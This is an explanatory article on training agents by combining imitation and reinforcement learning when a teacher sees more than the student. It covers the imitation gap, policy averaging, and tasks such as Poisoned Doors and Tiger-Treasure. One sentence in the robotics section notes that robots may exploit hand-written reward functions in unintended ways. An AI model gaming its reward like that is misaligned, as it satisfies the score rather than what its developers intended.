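# Combining imitation and reinforcement learning losses when the true reward is available, and what happens when it is not

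## Learning from an expert and learning from reward

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning both train an agent, such as a robot or a language model, to make a series of decisions. In imitation learning the agent copies an expert, while in reinforcement learning it learns by trial and error, using a reward, which is a number that scores what happens. Many training methods combine the two by minimising the sum of an imitation loss and a reinforcement learning loss. This approach arose in robotics and simulated control, and developers of language models now use it widely. It matters most when the expert can see things that the agent cannot, because copying alone can then fail badly. Training on the reward as well can correct this, provided that someone can write the reward down.

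The usual name for the expert is the *teacher*, and for the agent in training, the *student*.

### Acting on partial information

A robot starts at cell 0 in a corridor of nine cells, numbered −4 to 4. The goal is equally likely to be at either end, and the robot can see only its own cell and the cells next to it. Each action moves it one cell left or right. It receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and 0 at every other step. This example is a small version of the 1D-Lighthouse task from *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020).

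The *state* s is everything that bears on what happens next: here, the robot's cell and the goal's side. An *observation* o is the part that reaches the robot. The *history* h is the record of all observations and actions so far. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. The teacher's policy, μ(a|s), reads the state, and the student's policy, π(a|h), has only the history to go on. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, discounted for delay:

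G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that an early success counts for more than a late one.

If the student could observe the state, its problem would be a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution, a reward function, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which depend only on the current state and action. The corridor is instead a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds a set of observations and the probability of each one. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues, 2022) defines the aim as finding the history policy π with the highest expected return, J(π).

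The robot needs the whole history because its current observation can be the same in situations that call for different actions. Suppose it has walked right, found the right end empty and returned to cell 0. It sees three blank cells, as it did at the start, but now the only sensible direction is left.

A teacher that knows the goal's side walks straight there in 4 steps. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.9³, or about 0.73, the highest possible. A student's best strategy is to pick a side, walk to cell 3 and look. Half the time the goal is there and the trip takes 4 steps. Otherwise the robot has to walk all the way back, and the trip takes 10. The student's expected return is therefore about 0.56. This is the fair standard for a student, since no training method can make the robot see further.

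For larger problems, nobody can compute the best history policy exactly. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the common shortcuts are to give the student its last few observations or to use a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the past. A window of three observations is too short for the corridor because the robot's last three views are all blank by the time it is back at cell 0. Recurrent policies often work well, but they typically do not plan actions whose only use is to gather information.

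### Copying the teacher

The simplest form of imitation is *behavioural cloning*, which treats the teacher's choices as the right answers in an ordinary prediction problem. The student minimises the cross-entropy between the teacher's action probabilities and its own,

L(π) = −E[ Σₐ μ(a|s) log π(a|h) ],

averaged over situations that the training data contain. The loss is large when the student gives a low probability to an action that the teacher favours. If the data record only the action that the teacher took, the loss at each step reduces to −log π(a|h). A student that gives the right action a probability of one half pays 0.69, and one that gives it 0.99 pays 0.01. For continuous actions, such as motor commands, the squared difference between the two actions often takes the place of cross-entropy. No reward appears anywhere, and the student does no exploring.

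The student's errors can compound when it acts for itself. If a car drifts a little towards the kerb, the student sees the road from a position that a good driver is rarely in, so the training data contain few examples of what to do next. The student is then more likely to err again and drift further. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the classic bound on these *compounding errors*. Suppose the student errs with probability ε in the states that the teacher visits, the task lasts T steps and the penalty at each step is at most 1. The student's total penalty can then exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the student can err, and the other from the number of steps that a single error can affect. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 for a task of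 100 steps and 40 for one of 200.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The first student learns to copy the teacher's runs. The student then acts, and the teacher labels every state the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there. These labels are added to the data, a new student trains on all the data, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the teacher can take some of the actions itself, because a poor student reaches states that a better one will never see.

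After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate on states that the students visited. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. In the corridor, if each step costs 1, u is 2, because the wrong step takes one move and undoing it takes another. Beside a cliff, u can be as large as T, and then DAgger's guarantee is no better than the old one. In the DAgger paper's tests, which included a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger beat the earlier methods.

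It is now less clear that behavioural cloning deserves its bad reputation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that with the log loss above, its error need only grow linearly with the length of the task. The result assumes a deterministic teacher, a student that uses the same parameters at every time step, and a class of possible students that includes an exact copy of the teacher. Under these assumptions alone, querying the teacher online brings no improvement. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the student did no worse on longer tasks once the rewards were put on a common scale.

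On the other side, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) contains proofs that simple imitation algorithms can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. (The simulated walker has continuous actions too, so this is a result about what can happen, and plenty of tasks will be kinder.)

The assumption that some possible student copies the teacher exactly can fail when the student sees less than the teacher. It fails in the corridor because the teacher's first step depends on which side the goal is on, and nothing in the student's history at that point reveals the side. More demonstrations cannot drive ε to zero, and neither can DAgger, which only collects more answers from the same better-informed teacher. The resulting difference between the two policies is the *imitation gap*.

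### Learning from reward

A *policy-gradient* method changes the student's parameters in the direction that raises its expected return. The student runs some episodes, and the method makes each action it took more likely in proportion to the return that followed. In symbols, the gradient is

∇J(π) = E[ G · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|hₜ) ].

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivation. The probability of an episode is a product of the student's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the student's parameters. So the student can learn without a model of the environment. But the learning signal is noisy, because a good episode raises the probability of every action in it, including the bad ones,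 and it takes many episodes to average this out. The basic method also needs fresh episodes from the current policy after each update.

*Actor-critic* methods reduce the noise by training a critic alongside the student, which is the actor. The critic is a second learned function that estimates the return expected from a given point onwards. The update uses the *advantage*, A = Q − V, instead of the raw return, where Q is the expected return after taking a particular action and V is the average of Q over the actions the policy might take. This makes an action more likely if it does better than the student's average and less likely if it does worse, even in an episode that ended well for other reasons.

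Neither method makes much progress until the agent receives some reward. Under *sparse reward*, where nearly every step earns zero, most episodes have a return of zero, and a batch of such episodes produces no update in the formula above. In the corridor, a robot that steps at random, turning back when it hits the wrong end, needs 3N² steps on average to reach a goal N cells away, which is 48 steps when N is 4 and 30,000 when N is 100. Weihs and colleagues describe a much harder case, a door that opens only when the agent enters the right code. If the code is ten symbols long and each symbol has ten possible values, a random attempt succeeds once in ten billion tries and a nearly correct code earns nothing, but a single demonstration would make the search unnecessary.

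### What training can use and the student cannot

During training, a developer may have up to three privileges: seeing the hidden state, asking the teacher what it would do in any situation, and receiving the true reward, which defines success in the task. The deployed student has none of them. The robot in the corridor, for example, has only its three-cell view and its memory.

*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) separates two main uses of access to the hidden state. A developer can train a teacher that reads the state and then have the student imitate it. Alternatively, the critic can read the state while the actor does not, which is called *asymmetric actor-critic*. The critic can do this because it is used only during training. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) consider access to the full state often unrealistic. Their paper, *Informed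 Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, proves that a critic can use any signal that depends on the state and still give policy-gradient estimates that are correct on average.

The privileges can be available separately. A log of someone's driving provides none of them, even though the driver saw far more than the car's camera did. An instructor in the passenger seat can answer queries but supplies neither a file of hidden states nor a reward. Behavioural cloning needs only the log, DAgger needs the instructor, and reinforcement learning needs the reward.

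In a simulator all three are easy to provide. The program has to store the state to compute the next moment, so the training code can read it. In the corridor, a teacher that works from every cell takes one line of code, which compares the robot's position with the goal's, and the reward takes one more line. For harder tasks, *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which is to train a teacher on the hidden state by reinforcement learning and then distil it into a student with DAgger. The trained teacher is a program, so it can label as many states as anyone likes. The recipe has worked for autonomous driving and for robots. A failed attempt uses only computing time, and the simulator can restart the task at once.

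On a physical robot, each attempt takes up robot time and human attention and wears out the machine, as *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) points out, and somebody usually has to put the objects back. One project it cites trained a robotic hand for over 60 hours without human resets by choosing tasks that undo one another. Exploration can also be dangerous. The reward is hard to compute too, because no stored state records whether a cup is properly on the shelf. According to *RoboReward* (2026), reinforcement learning on real robots has depended on people to score the results or on reward functions that engineers wrote by hand. Gammelli and colleagues warn that such functions are hard to design and that a robot may exploit them in unintended ways.

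Human teachers are also hard to query. DAgger asks a person to say what they would do while the student is driving. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that people steer well only when they feel the car respond, and that letting a half-trained student drive is unsafe. In their variant, the human watches, takes over when the situation looks dangerous and then hands back control, and only these recoveries add new labels. They started every student from 10,000 labels and added up to 2,000 in each of five further rounds. In a simulated task of weaving between stationary cars, their method learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became erratic in the later rounds, when the student was in control more of the time. They suspect the human's labels had deteriorated. Even when the labels are good, Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World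 Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, list fatigue, delay and cost among the limits on how long a person can keep correcting a robot.

People combine imitation with reinforcement learning because a teacher can lead the student to rewards it would almost never find by chance, and training on the reward can correct the student where the teacher's actions make sense only with information the student lacks. The simplest method is to train on a weighted sum of the two losses.

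## The imitation gap

Weihs and colleagues proved that a student that copies a better-informed teacher as well as possible learns the average of what the teacher does across all the situations that look the same to the student. This averaging does no harm in some tasks, but in others it makes the student do worse than one with no teacher.

### Policy averaging

Weihs and colleagues describe the student's view with a *filtration function* f, which takes the full state s and returns the part the student sees. Their state includes the past, so f(s) is the student's whole history h. A policy is *f-restricted* if it acts the same way in any two states that look the same to the student, so that f(s) = f(s′) implies π(s) = π(s′). At the start of the corridor, "goal on the left" and "goal on the right" are different states with the same h, so an f-restricted policy has to use the same action probabilities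 in both.

Let d be the distribution of states in the training data, and let πᴵᴸ be the f-restricted policy with the lowest cross-entropy loss under d. Weihs and colleagues say there is an *imitation gap* wherever πᴵᴸ differs from the teacher's policy μ. Since πᴵᴸ is the policy that imitation would produce with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the gap doesn't include errors from poor training.

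The policy-averaging theorem gives πᴵᴸ exactly. If the student is able to represent every f-restricted policy, then

πᴵᴸ(a|h) = E[ μ(a|S) | f(S) = h ],

where S is a state drawn from d. To prove it, take the cross-entropy loss from the previous section, with h = f(s), and sort the states into groups that share a history. Within a group, log π(a|h) is the same for every state, so it comes outside the average. What remains is the teacher's mean probability for each action, m(a|h) = E[ μ(a|S) | f(S) = h ], and the loss becomes

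L(π) = −E[ Σₐ m(a|H) log π(a|H) ], with H = f(S).

For each history, the sum with its minus sign is the cross-entropy between m and π. It equals the entropy of m, which the student cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between m and π, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are equal. The student can choose its action probabilities separately for each history, so the loss is lowest when π = m everywhere.

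Training cannot remove the entropy term from the loss. In the corridor, m is one half in each direction at the start, so the loss there cannot fall below log 2, about 0.69.

The average depends on the training data. If the goal is on the right in 80% of training episodes, the ideal imitator steps right first 80% of the time, although it would do better to go right every time. With the squared loss for continuous actions, the student learns the mean of the teacher's actions. If the teacher swerves left around a tree in half the episodes and right in the other half, for reasons the student cannot see, the student steers straight at the tree.

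The student learns an average of the teacher's action probabilities over the states the student might be in. If the teacher gives an action zero probability in all of those states, the student does too, however useful the action would be.

### Poisoned Doors

Weihs and colleagues built a small task, Poisoned Doors, in which this leads to very poor results. The agent faces four doors. Door 1 has the code lock from the previous section. The right code gives a reward of 1, a wrong code gives 0, and the code is the same in every episode. The other three doors open without a code. In each episode, one of these three, chosen at random, gives a reward of 2 and the other two give −2. The teacher's input includes which door was chosen, so it always opens that door and gets 2.

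To the student the three open doors look alike. The teacher's average over the three equally likely cases is a probability of one third for each open door and zero for door 1. The ideal imitator therefore has an expected return of

(1/3) × 2 + (2/3) × (−2) = −2/3.

An agent that does not know the draw does best by entering the code at door 1, which earns 1 every time. The teacher never touches door 1, so the imitator cannot learn the code from its demonstrations. The imitator earns less as the number of doors grows. With N doors, one good and N − 2 bad, it earns −2(N−3)/(N−1) on average, which is about −1.56 for ten doors.

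The experimental results were close to the theory. The code had ten symbols with three possible values each, which gives 59,049 codes. Weihs and colleagues trained every method with 50 random choices of settings and estimated the score of the best of ten. The four pure imitation methods, including DAgger, scored between −0.62 and −0.59. The small difference from −0.67 is probably due to taking the best of ten. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, which is what an agent gets for choosing door 1 and entering a wrong code. Only Weihs and colleagues' own method, which sets the weight on imitation state by state, reached 1.

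### Teachers that see further

In the corridor, the ideal imitator goes left or right with equal probability until it reaches cell 3 or cell −3, where one of the ends comes into view. This takes 9 steps on average. Seeing the end reveals where the goal is, which is one step away half the time and seven steps away otherwise. The whole trip takes 13 steps on average, compared with 7 for the best student and 4 for the teacher. With γ = 0.9, the imitator's expected return is about 0.36, against 0.56 for the best student. The difference grows with the corridor's length. If the ends are 100 cells away, the imitator needs 9,901 steps on average and the best student needs 199.

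Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version, 2D-Lighthouse, in which the reward is in a randomly chosen corner of a square grid. An agent with viewing radius i sees i cells in every direction. The researchers varied the student's radius i and the teacher's radius j over the odd numbers from 1 to 15, with j at least as large as i. Each teacher followed the best policy for its own radius, so a short-sighted teacher searched the corners just as a short-sighted student should. For each pair of radii, they trained 25 students by behavioural cloning, ran each one on 200 random episodes and recorded the average episode length. The conditions favoured imitation, since the researchers tuned the learning rate for cloning and the students' networks were large enough to represent every f-restricted policy.

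Students with the same viewing radius as their teacher were close to optimal. When the teacher could see even a little further, the students took far longer to find the reward. However, the largest differences in radius did not always produce the worst students. The authors attribute this to the distribution of training states, which is fixed in the theorem but shifted in the experiment as the student learned.

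Equal radii did not guarantee success either. Within 300,000 training steps, the share of cloned students that came within 5% of the optimum ranged from 52% at radius 5 to 100% at radii 1 and 15. For DAgger at radius 7, the share was 8%. Some of the poor results with unequal radii may therefore be ordinary training failures, but such failures can hardly explain why students did so much worse when the teacher could see slightly farther than they could.

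### Lost behaviour and lost return

The imitation gap is a difference in behaviour, and it does not say how much the difference costs. For that, Nguyen and colleagues define the *optimality gap*,

G(μ) = V* − Vᴵᴸ(μ),

where V* is the expected return of the best history policy and Vᴵᴸ(μ) is the expected return of the ideal imitator of μ. It is 1 − (−2/3) = 5/3 in Poisoned Doors and about 0.20 in the corridor.

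Suppose door 1 can no longer be opened. The teacher and the imitator behave as before, so the teacher still earns 8/3 more than the imitator and the imitation gap is unchanged. But an agent that does not know the draw can now do no better than guess, so the optimality gap is zero and no training method could recover any of the difference.

A small imitation gap can also come with a large loss of reward. Imagine a path of 1,000 steps that ends at two doors, one of which leads to the goal. A sign just off the path shows which one. The teacher already knows, so it walks past the sign. The ideal imitator matches the teacher at 999 steps, guesses at the last one and fails half the time, while a student that stopped to read the sign would never fail. The imitator loses half of the available reward, even though the imitation gap averaged over the steps is tiny.

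When the optimality gap is small, plain imitation can be the best choice. Nguyen and colleagues used a maze-like 25-by-25 grid in which the student saw only its surroundings and the teacher saw everything. Their best routes were similar, and behavioural cloning beat both of the tested methods that also used the reward. The optimality gap is the more useful of the two quantities for choosing a training method, but it is harder to measure because it requires V*, which nobody can compute for a large problem.

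Papers do not always distinguish these quantities. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) defines an "average imitation gap" as the teacher's return minus the student's, averaged over time steps. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) also uses "imitation gap" for a difference in performance. This difference would be large with door 1 bricked up, even though the student is already doing as well as it can.

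*Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls an expert "impossibly good" if its extra information lets it get more reward than any policy without that information could. The teachers in Poisoned Doors and the corridor are both impossibly good. But a teacher can be impossible to copy without being impossibly good. For example, if it chooses between two equally short routes using information hidden from the imitator, the imitator picks a route at random and gets the same reward.

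### Three causes of failed imitation

The compounding errors of the previous section can ruin an imitator even when it sees everything the teacher sees. They start from mistakes in fitting the teacher, so more data, a larger network or a round of DAgger will reduce them. Missing information is a separate problem, and Mammadov and colleagues distinguished the two with a control experiment. In their Corners task, the goal is in one of the four corners of a 9-by-9 grid, and only the teacher sees which one. The student sees only its own position and previous action. Cloning succeeded in 24% of episodes and DAgger in 38%, while reinforcement learning from the same limited view succeeded in all of them. When the researchers repeated the training with students that saw what the teacher saw, both imitation methods reached 100%. In three other tasks, every imitation method they tried also came close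 to the teacher or matched it once the information was the same.

#### Information that memory can recover

A student can sometimes recover hidden information from its past observations. A single camera image does not show how fast a robot is moving, but the robot's velocity can be estimated from its change in position between two images. A student that sees one image at a time has to average the teacher's actions over all possible velocities, but it can avoid this by remembering a few images. In a simulated moon landing where Nguyen and colleagues hid parts of the state, such as velocities, DAgger did quite well with a student that had a memory.

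Song and colleagues worked out how nearly the history must reveal the state. Given its history, a student can hold a *belief*, which is a probability for each state it might be in. Their *decodability error* at a given step is the chance that the likeliest of these states is the wrong one:

εₜ = E[ 1 − maxₛ b(s|hₜ) ].

A student that draws a state at random from its belief and does what the teacher would do there also follows the averaged policy. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, the student's expected return is at most 2 Σₜ εₜ below the teacher's. An error of 0.001 at each of 100 steps therefore lowers the expected return by at most 0.2. In the corridor, the error is one half at every step until an end comes into view, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. Randomness in the environment also makes the past less informative about the present. In experiments, adding motor noise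 to simulated walking tasks made copying less competitive with reinforcement learning.

*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* identifies a condition under which copying is also efficient. The *deterministic filter* condition requires that the first observation determines the starting state and that, after that, the previous state, the last action and the new observation together determine the current state. The data and computation needed for copying then grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The paper also shows that copying can miss the best policies under a weaker condition, where observations always carry some information about the state.

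Memory can also do harm if the student learns to use it only from the teacher's records. Swamy and colleagues studied a game with five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. After each pull, the student receives a "right" or "wrong" signal, which is sometimes false. The teacher knows the correct lever and usually pulls it. A student trained only on the teacher's records started with a random lever and, under many settings of the game, kept pulling it forever. In one such case, it was still right only one time in five after 2,000 pulls. A student trained on its own pulls matched the teacher whenever the signals carried any information.

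Bayes' rule explains the difference. In the teacher's records, the probability that lever c is correct is

p(c|h) ∝ p(c) Πᵢ μ(aᵢ|c) p(oᵢ|aᵢ, c),

where aᵢ is a pull and oᵢ is the signal that follows it. The factor μ(aᵢ|c) belongs there because the teacher's pulls are themselves evidence about which lever is correct. The student's own pulls are not evidence, but a cloned student counts them anyway. Suppose the teacher is right 99% of the time and the signal 80% of the time. After one random pull and a "wrong" signal, the odds should be 4 to 1 against that lever compared with any other. The cloned student multiplies the odds in the lever's favour by 0.99/0.0025, or 396, and ends up at 99 to 1 for it. If it pulls the lever again and receives another "wrong", the odds go up by another factor of 99.

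Swamy and colleagues call this *latching*, and they cite reports of cloned driving systems that keep repeating their last steering or braking action. In their own tests, simulated running robots had to match a hidden target speed. Giving a cloned student its last five time steps sharply lowered its return, but there was no such sharp drop with DAgger.

The same problem occurs in the corridor. The teacher never turns round, so a student with memory that clones only the teacher's walks learns to keep repeating its first step, which is random. It soon reaches one end, and if the goal is not there, it faces a situation that no demonstration covers. Latching may also explain the 24% in Corners, since a student that picks one corner and stays with it would succeed a quarter of the time. Training a network with enough memory on data from the student's own attempts solves this kind of hidden-information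 problem.

#### Information that only a new action can reveal

In Car-Flag, a task from Nguyen and colleagues, a car has to reach a green flag that may be on its left or right, and it can find out which only by first visiting a blue flag. In another of their tasks, a robot finger has to find the larger of two bumps and must touch both to compare them. The teachers in these tasks know the answer, so they go straight to the target. DAgger could teach the car what to do after it has visited the blue flag, but none of the teacher's labels would direct it there to get the information.

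In a task from Weihs and colleagues, the student has to cross a grid in the dark, and one of its actions turns on the lights for the rest of the episode. The teacher can see in the dark, so it never uses the switch. The switch therefore has zero probability in every state that the student averages over, and the ideal imitator never uses it either. The imitation methods scored 0 when the obstacles were pools of lava, which end the episode. When walls replaced the lava, the best of these methods scored 0.11 out of a possible 1.

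More demonstrations and a bigger network cannot help here, because the policy-averaging theorem already grants the student unlimited data and the ability to represent any policy open to it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates the two sources of loss in a single bound. Over T steps, a cloned student's return falls short of the teacher's by at most

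T²(cε + 2δ),

where c is a constant that depends on the number of action dimensions, ε is the error in learning from the data and δ reflects the information that the teacher uses and the student's history lacks. More data reduces ε and leaves δ alone. If the history contains everything that the teacher uses, δ is zero. This is only an upper limit, and a large δ does little harm if the hidden information hardly affects the reward.

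Sometimes no action can reveal the missing fact in time, and the student's best option is to hedge. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) gives an example from hospital scheduling, where urgent patients tend to arrive late. One of the experts it tests knows all future arrivals and almost never turns an urgent patient away. Its imitator has to decide without that knowledge, and the mismatch harms its decisions however well it learns. Because the expert knows who is coming, it has no reason to hold places back just in case, so its demonstrations contain no examples of doing so. Door 1 in Poisoned Doors is likewise a safe choice that only an uninformed agent needs.

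## What the true reward adds to demonstrations

Instead of averaging the teacher's actions, a cleverer algorithm might infer the teacher's goal, allowing for the teacher's extra information, and look for the best way to achieve that goal without it. But sometimes no algorithm can succeed from demonstrations alone, because the same demonstrations fit two tasks that require opposite behaviour.

### The Tiger-Treasure problem

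*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) adapts a classic puzzle about acting under uncertainty. Gold is behind one of two doors and a tiger is behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely. Opening the door to the gold gives a reward of 10, opening the door to the tiger gives −100, and either one ends the episode. The student has to open a door eventually, but it can listen first, for a reward of −1. In the simplest version, listening always reveals where the tiger is. The teacher already knows, so it opens the door to the gold without ever listening.

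Without discounting, an imitator that opens a door at random earns (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average. A student that listens first earns 10 − 1 = 9.

Vuorio and colleagues fix the penalty for listening at 1, but suppose it varies. If the penalty is c, a student that listens earns 10 − c, which is better than the −45 from guessing exactly when c is below 55. The student should therefore listen when the penalty is 1 and guess when it is 60, because listening would then earn it −50. The teacher's demonstrations are identical in both cases.

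### Why no algorithm can recover the missing information

The general argument goes as follows.

1. The teacher already knows a fact that the student would have to pay to discover.
2. A teacher that acts optimally therefore never pays to discover it, whether the price is high or low.
3. The student's best policy depends on the price.
4. The learning algorithm receives no information about the reward except through the teacher's actions.

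The algorithm therefore has the same input whether c is 1 or 60, so it produces the same student, which cannot be the best one in both cases. If this student listens with probability q, it loses 54(1 − q) on average compared with the best policy when c is 1, and 5q when c is 60. The safest compromise is to listen about 92% of the time, which loses about 4.6 in either case, because any other q loses more in one of them.

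More demonstrations or DAgger would not help the student learn what listening costs, because the teacher's answers are the same whatever the cost. A perfect model of the environment without the reward would not help either. If listening were right only 85% of the time, the student could learn this by practising in a simulator with no reward. Listening once would then be worthwhile at any cost below 38.5, but the student still would not know the cost.

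*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer the reward from the teacher's behaviour, has the same difficulty. Vuorio and colleagues point out that many different reward functions can explain the same demonstrations equally well. The demonstrations reveal neither the penalty c for listening nor how much the two rooms differ in value. If the rooms are worth G and L, with G the larger, listening is worthwhile when c is below (G − L)/2, but the demonstrations show only that G is larger than L. If the second room held 9 in gold instead of a tiger, the teacher would behave just as before, but listening would be worth at most half a point.

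Demonstrations are more useful when the teacher's best action is also the student's. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia and Dyer, 2025) studies such a case with multi-armed bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Before it starts, the learner sees the outcomes that an expert got from the best option. Jarne Ornia and Dyer proved that these data tighten a bound on the learner's *regret*, the reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. The amount of tightening depends on the mutual information between the data and the best option, which measures how much the data reveal about which option is best. In Tiger-Treasure, if c is equally likely to be 1 or 60, the mutual information between the demonstrations and the student's best first action is zero.

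### What a reward signal supplies

With a reward, the student can learn the value of actions that nobody demonstrated. If it listens once and then opens the right door, it receives 9 in one version of the problem and −50 in the other. It can learn this by trying the action, without knowing the reward function in advance.

The student can also test whether departing from the teacher increases its return. This comparison has to use the return the student would get by continuing on its own. If the teacher took over after the first action, listening would lead to a return of 10 − c and opening the right door to 10, so listening would always look worse. If the student continues on its own, listening leads to 10 − c and guessing to −45, so listening has an advantage of 55 − c over guessing.

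A critic that estimates such advantages needs the student's history as well as the hidden state. Listening doesn't change which door the tiger is behind, but the student can expect −45 if it guesses without listening and 10 from then on once it has heard the tiger. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* confirms that a critic given only the state produces biased estimates of the values needed for the student's policy gradient.

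Advantages can also be used to choose which demonstrated actions to copy. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) does this for robots that must act to see better. Its method, asymmetric advantage weighted regression, trains the student by supervised learning on recorded actions, weighting each action in the loss by its estimated advantage. Like the critic in asymmetric actor-critic, the advantage estimator can use information that the student lacks. The paper shows that an estimator limited to the student's information does not lead to the correct solution.

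A reward lets the student do better than a teacher that makes mistakes. Suppose a teacher in Tiger-Treasure is confident about where the gold is but right only 90% of the time. It earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average. A student that had the same flawed information and copied the teacher perfectly would also earn −1. A student that learned from the reward to listen, which carries a penalty of 1, would earn 9.

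*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) compared copying a teacher with learning from the reward. It trained a teacher on the full state until the teacher performed the task perfectly, then trained students to copy it by behavioural cloning or DAgger. These students improved faster at first than students that learned from the reward with a critic that had access to the state, but they levelled off at lower performance. Their head start is smaller than it looks, because the comparison leaves out the time spent training the teacher. The experiment does not separate the effect of missing information from ordinary copying errors, so it is weaker evidence for the imitation gap than the controlled tests in Corners.

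In simulation, developers often already have the reward they used to train the teacher. The standard recipe ignores it while the student copies the teacher. Using it again would require more training, but developers wouldn't have to design a new reward.

### What it leaves to exploration

The student can learn an action's value from the reward only if it tries the action. The ideal imitator in Tiger-Treasure never listens, so reinforcement learning that starts from that policy will get no information about listening. A real network usually gives every action at least a small probability. If the probability of listening is 0.001, the student will first listen after about 1,000 episodes on average.

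Even then, listening may not seem worthwhile to a student that has not learned what the sounds mean. It will listen and then guess, which earns −45 − c, or c less than guessing straight away. The student has to learn to use the information before it benefits from listening. As with the blue flag in Car-Flag, DAgger can use the teacher to show the student what to do once it has the information, and the reward can then teach it to listen.

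Longer tasks can require a great deal of exploration. Song and colleagues cite a result for tasks in which the last L observations and actions together reveal the state exactly. Without access to the state during training, the number of episodes needed can grow as A^L in the worst case, where A is the number of actions. With four actions and L = 10, A^L is about a million. Access to the state during training removes this exponential growth.

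### When the teacher's advice is enough

The argument fails if the teacher has no more information than the student. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) proposes hiding some task information from the person giving the demonstrations. A blindfolded teacher in Tiger-Treasure would listen when the penalty for listening is 1 and guess when it is 60, so a student could copy it. But a teacher with less information may perform worse. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024), which analyses language-model agents, finds that a student's performance depends on both how good the teacher is and how closely the student can match it. Extra information improves the teacher but can make it harder to match.

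A teacher that makes mistakes can reveal something about the reward if it makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward. A common model of such a teacher gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the expected return after the action and τ controls how random the teacher's choices are. In Tiger-Treasure, this teacher would listen exp(−c/τ) times as often as it opened the correct door. With τ = 1, that is 0.37 times as often when c is 1 and practically never when c is 60. The learner would have to know τ to infer c, because the frequency of listening depends only on c/τ.

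Walsman and colleagues give criteria that a teacher must meet for its advice alone to lead the student to the best policy the student can follow. When a teacher doesn't meet these criteria, the researchers use the environment's reward, with a method called ELF Distillation.

Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, state a condition that is sufficient for imitation to work. They call a teacher's policy μ and the averaged policy πᴵᴸ an *identifiable* pair if

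E[ KL( μ(·|s) ‖ πᴵᴸ(·|h) ) ] = 0,

where the average is over the situations that the student reaches when it follows πᴵᴸ. The student then acts exactly as the teacher would and earns the same return. If the teacher is optimal given the full state, no student can do better, so the imitator has the best possible policy. For the guarantee to hold with any optimal teacher, each one has to form an identifiable pair with its own average.

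Warrington and colleagues consider this condition unlikely to hold in practice. In their Frozen Lake task, one of the nine squares in the middle of the lake has weak ice, and only the teacher can see which one. The reward is −2 for each step, +20 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting the weak ice. The teacher crosses the lake safely and averages 10.66. A student that imitates the teacher also crosses, but without knowing where the weak ice is, and averages −26.6. Walking around the lake would earn it 4. As in the hospital example, the student's best option is a cautious one that the teacher never demonstrates.

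A developer can partly check the condition without a reward. If the teacher is deterministic, the condition holds exactly when the student can predict all of the teacher's actions in the situations the student reaches, which reduces the imitation loss there to zero. In Tiger-Treasure, the loss at the first step stays at log 2. But a high loss does not prove that a reward would help, since guessing is the best policy when listening carries a penalty of 60. A high loss also doesn't prove that information is missing. In three simulated locomotion tasks, Song and colleagues found persistent errors in predicting the hidden state, particularly early in the episode. They took these errors as a sign that the observations did not fully reveal the state, but noted that poor training or an unsuitable network could also cause them.

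Imitation can fail even when observations are informative. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* measures how informative observations are with a number κ between 0 and 1. Any two beliefs about the state must predict distributions of observations that differ by at least κ times as much as the beliefs do. If κ is 1, a single observation reveals the state. For any κ strictly between 0 and 1, the paper constructs a task with one decision, two states, two observations and two actions in which the ideal imitator does worse than the best student. The reward is never more than 1, and the shortfall can be made at least as large as any number below (1 − κ)/4. The result holds for every measure of disagreement in a broad family that includes KL divergence, however the developer collects the training episodes.

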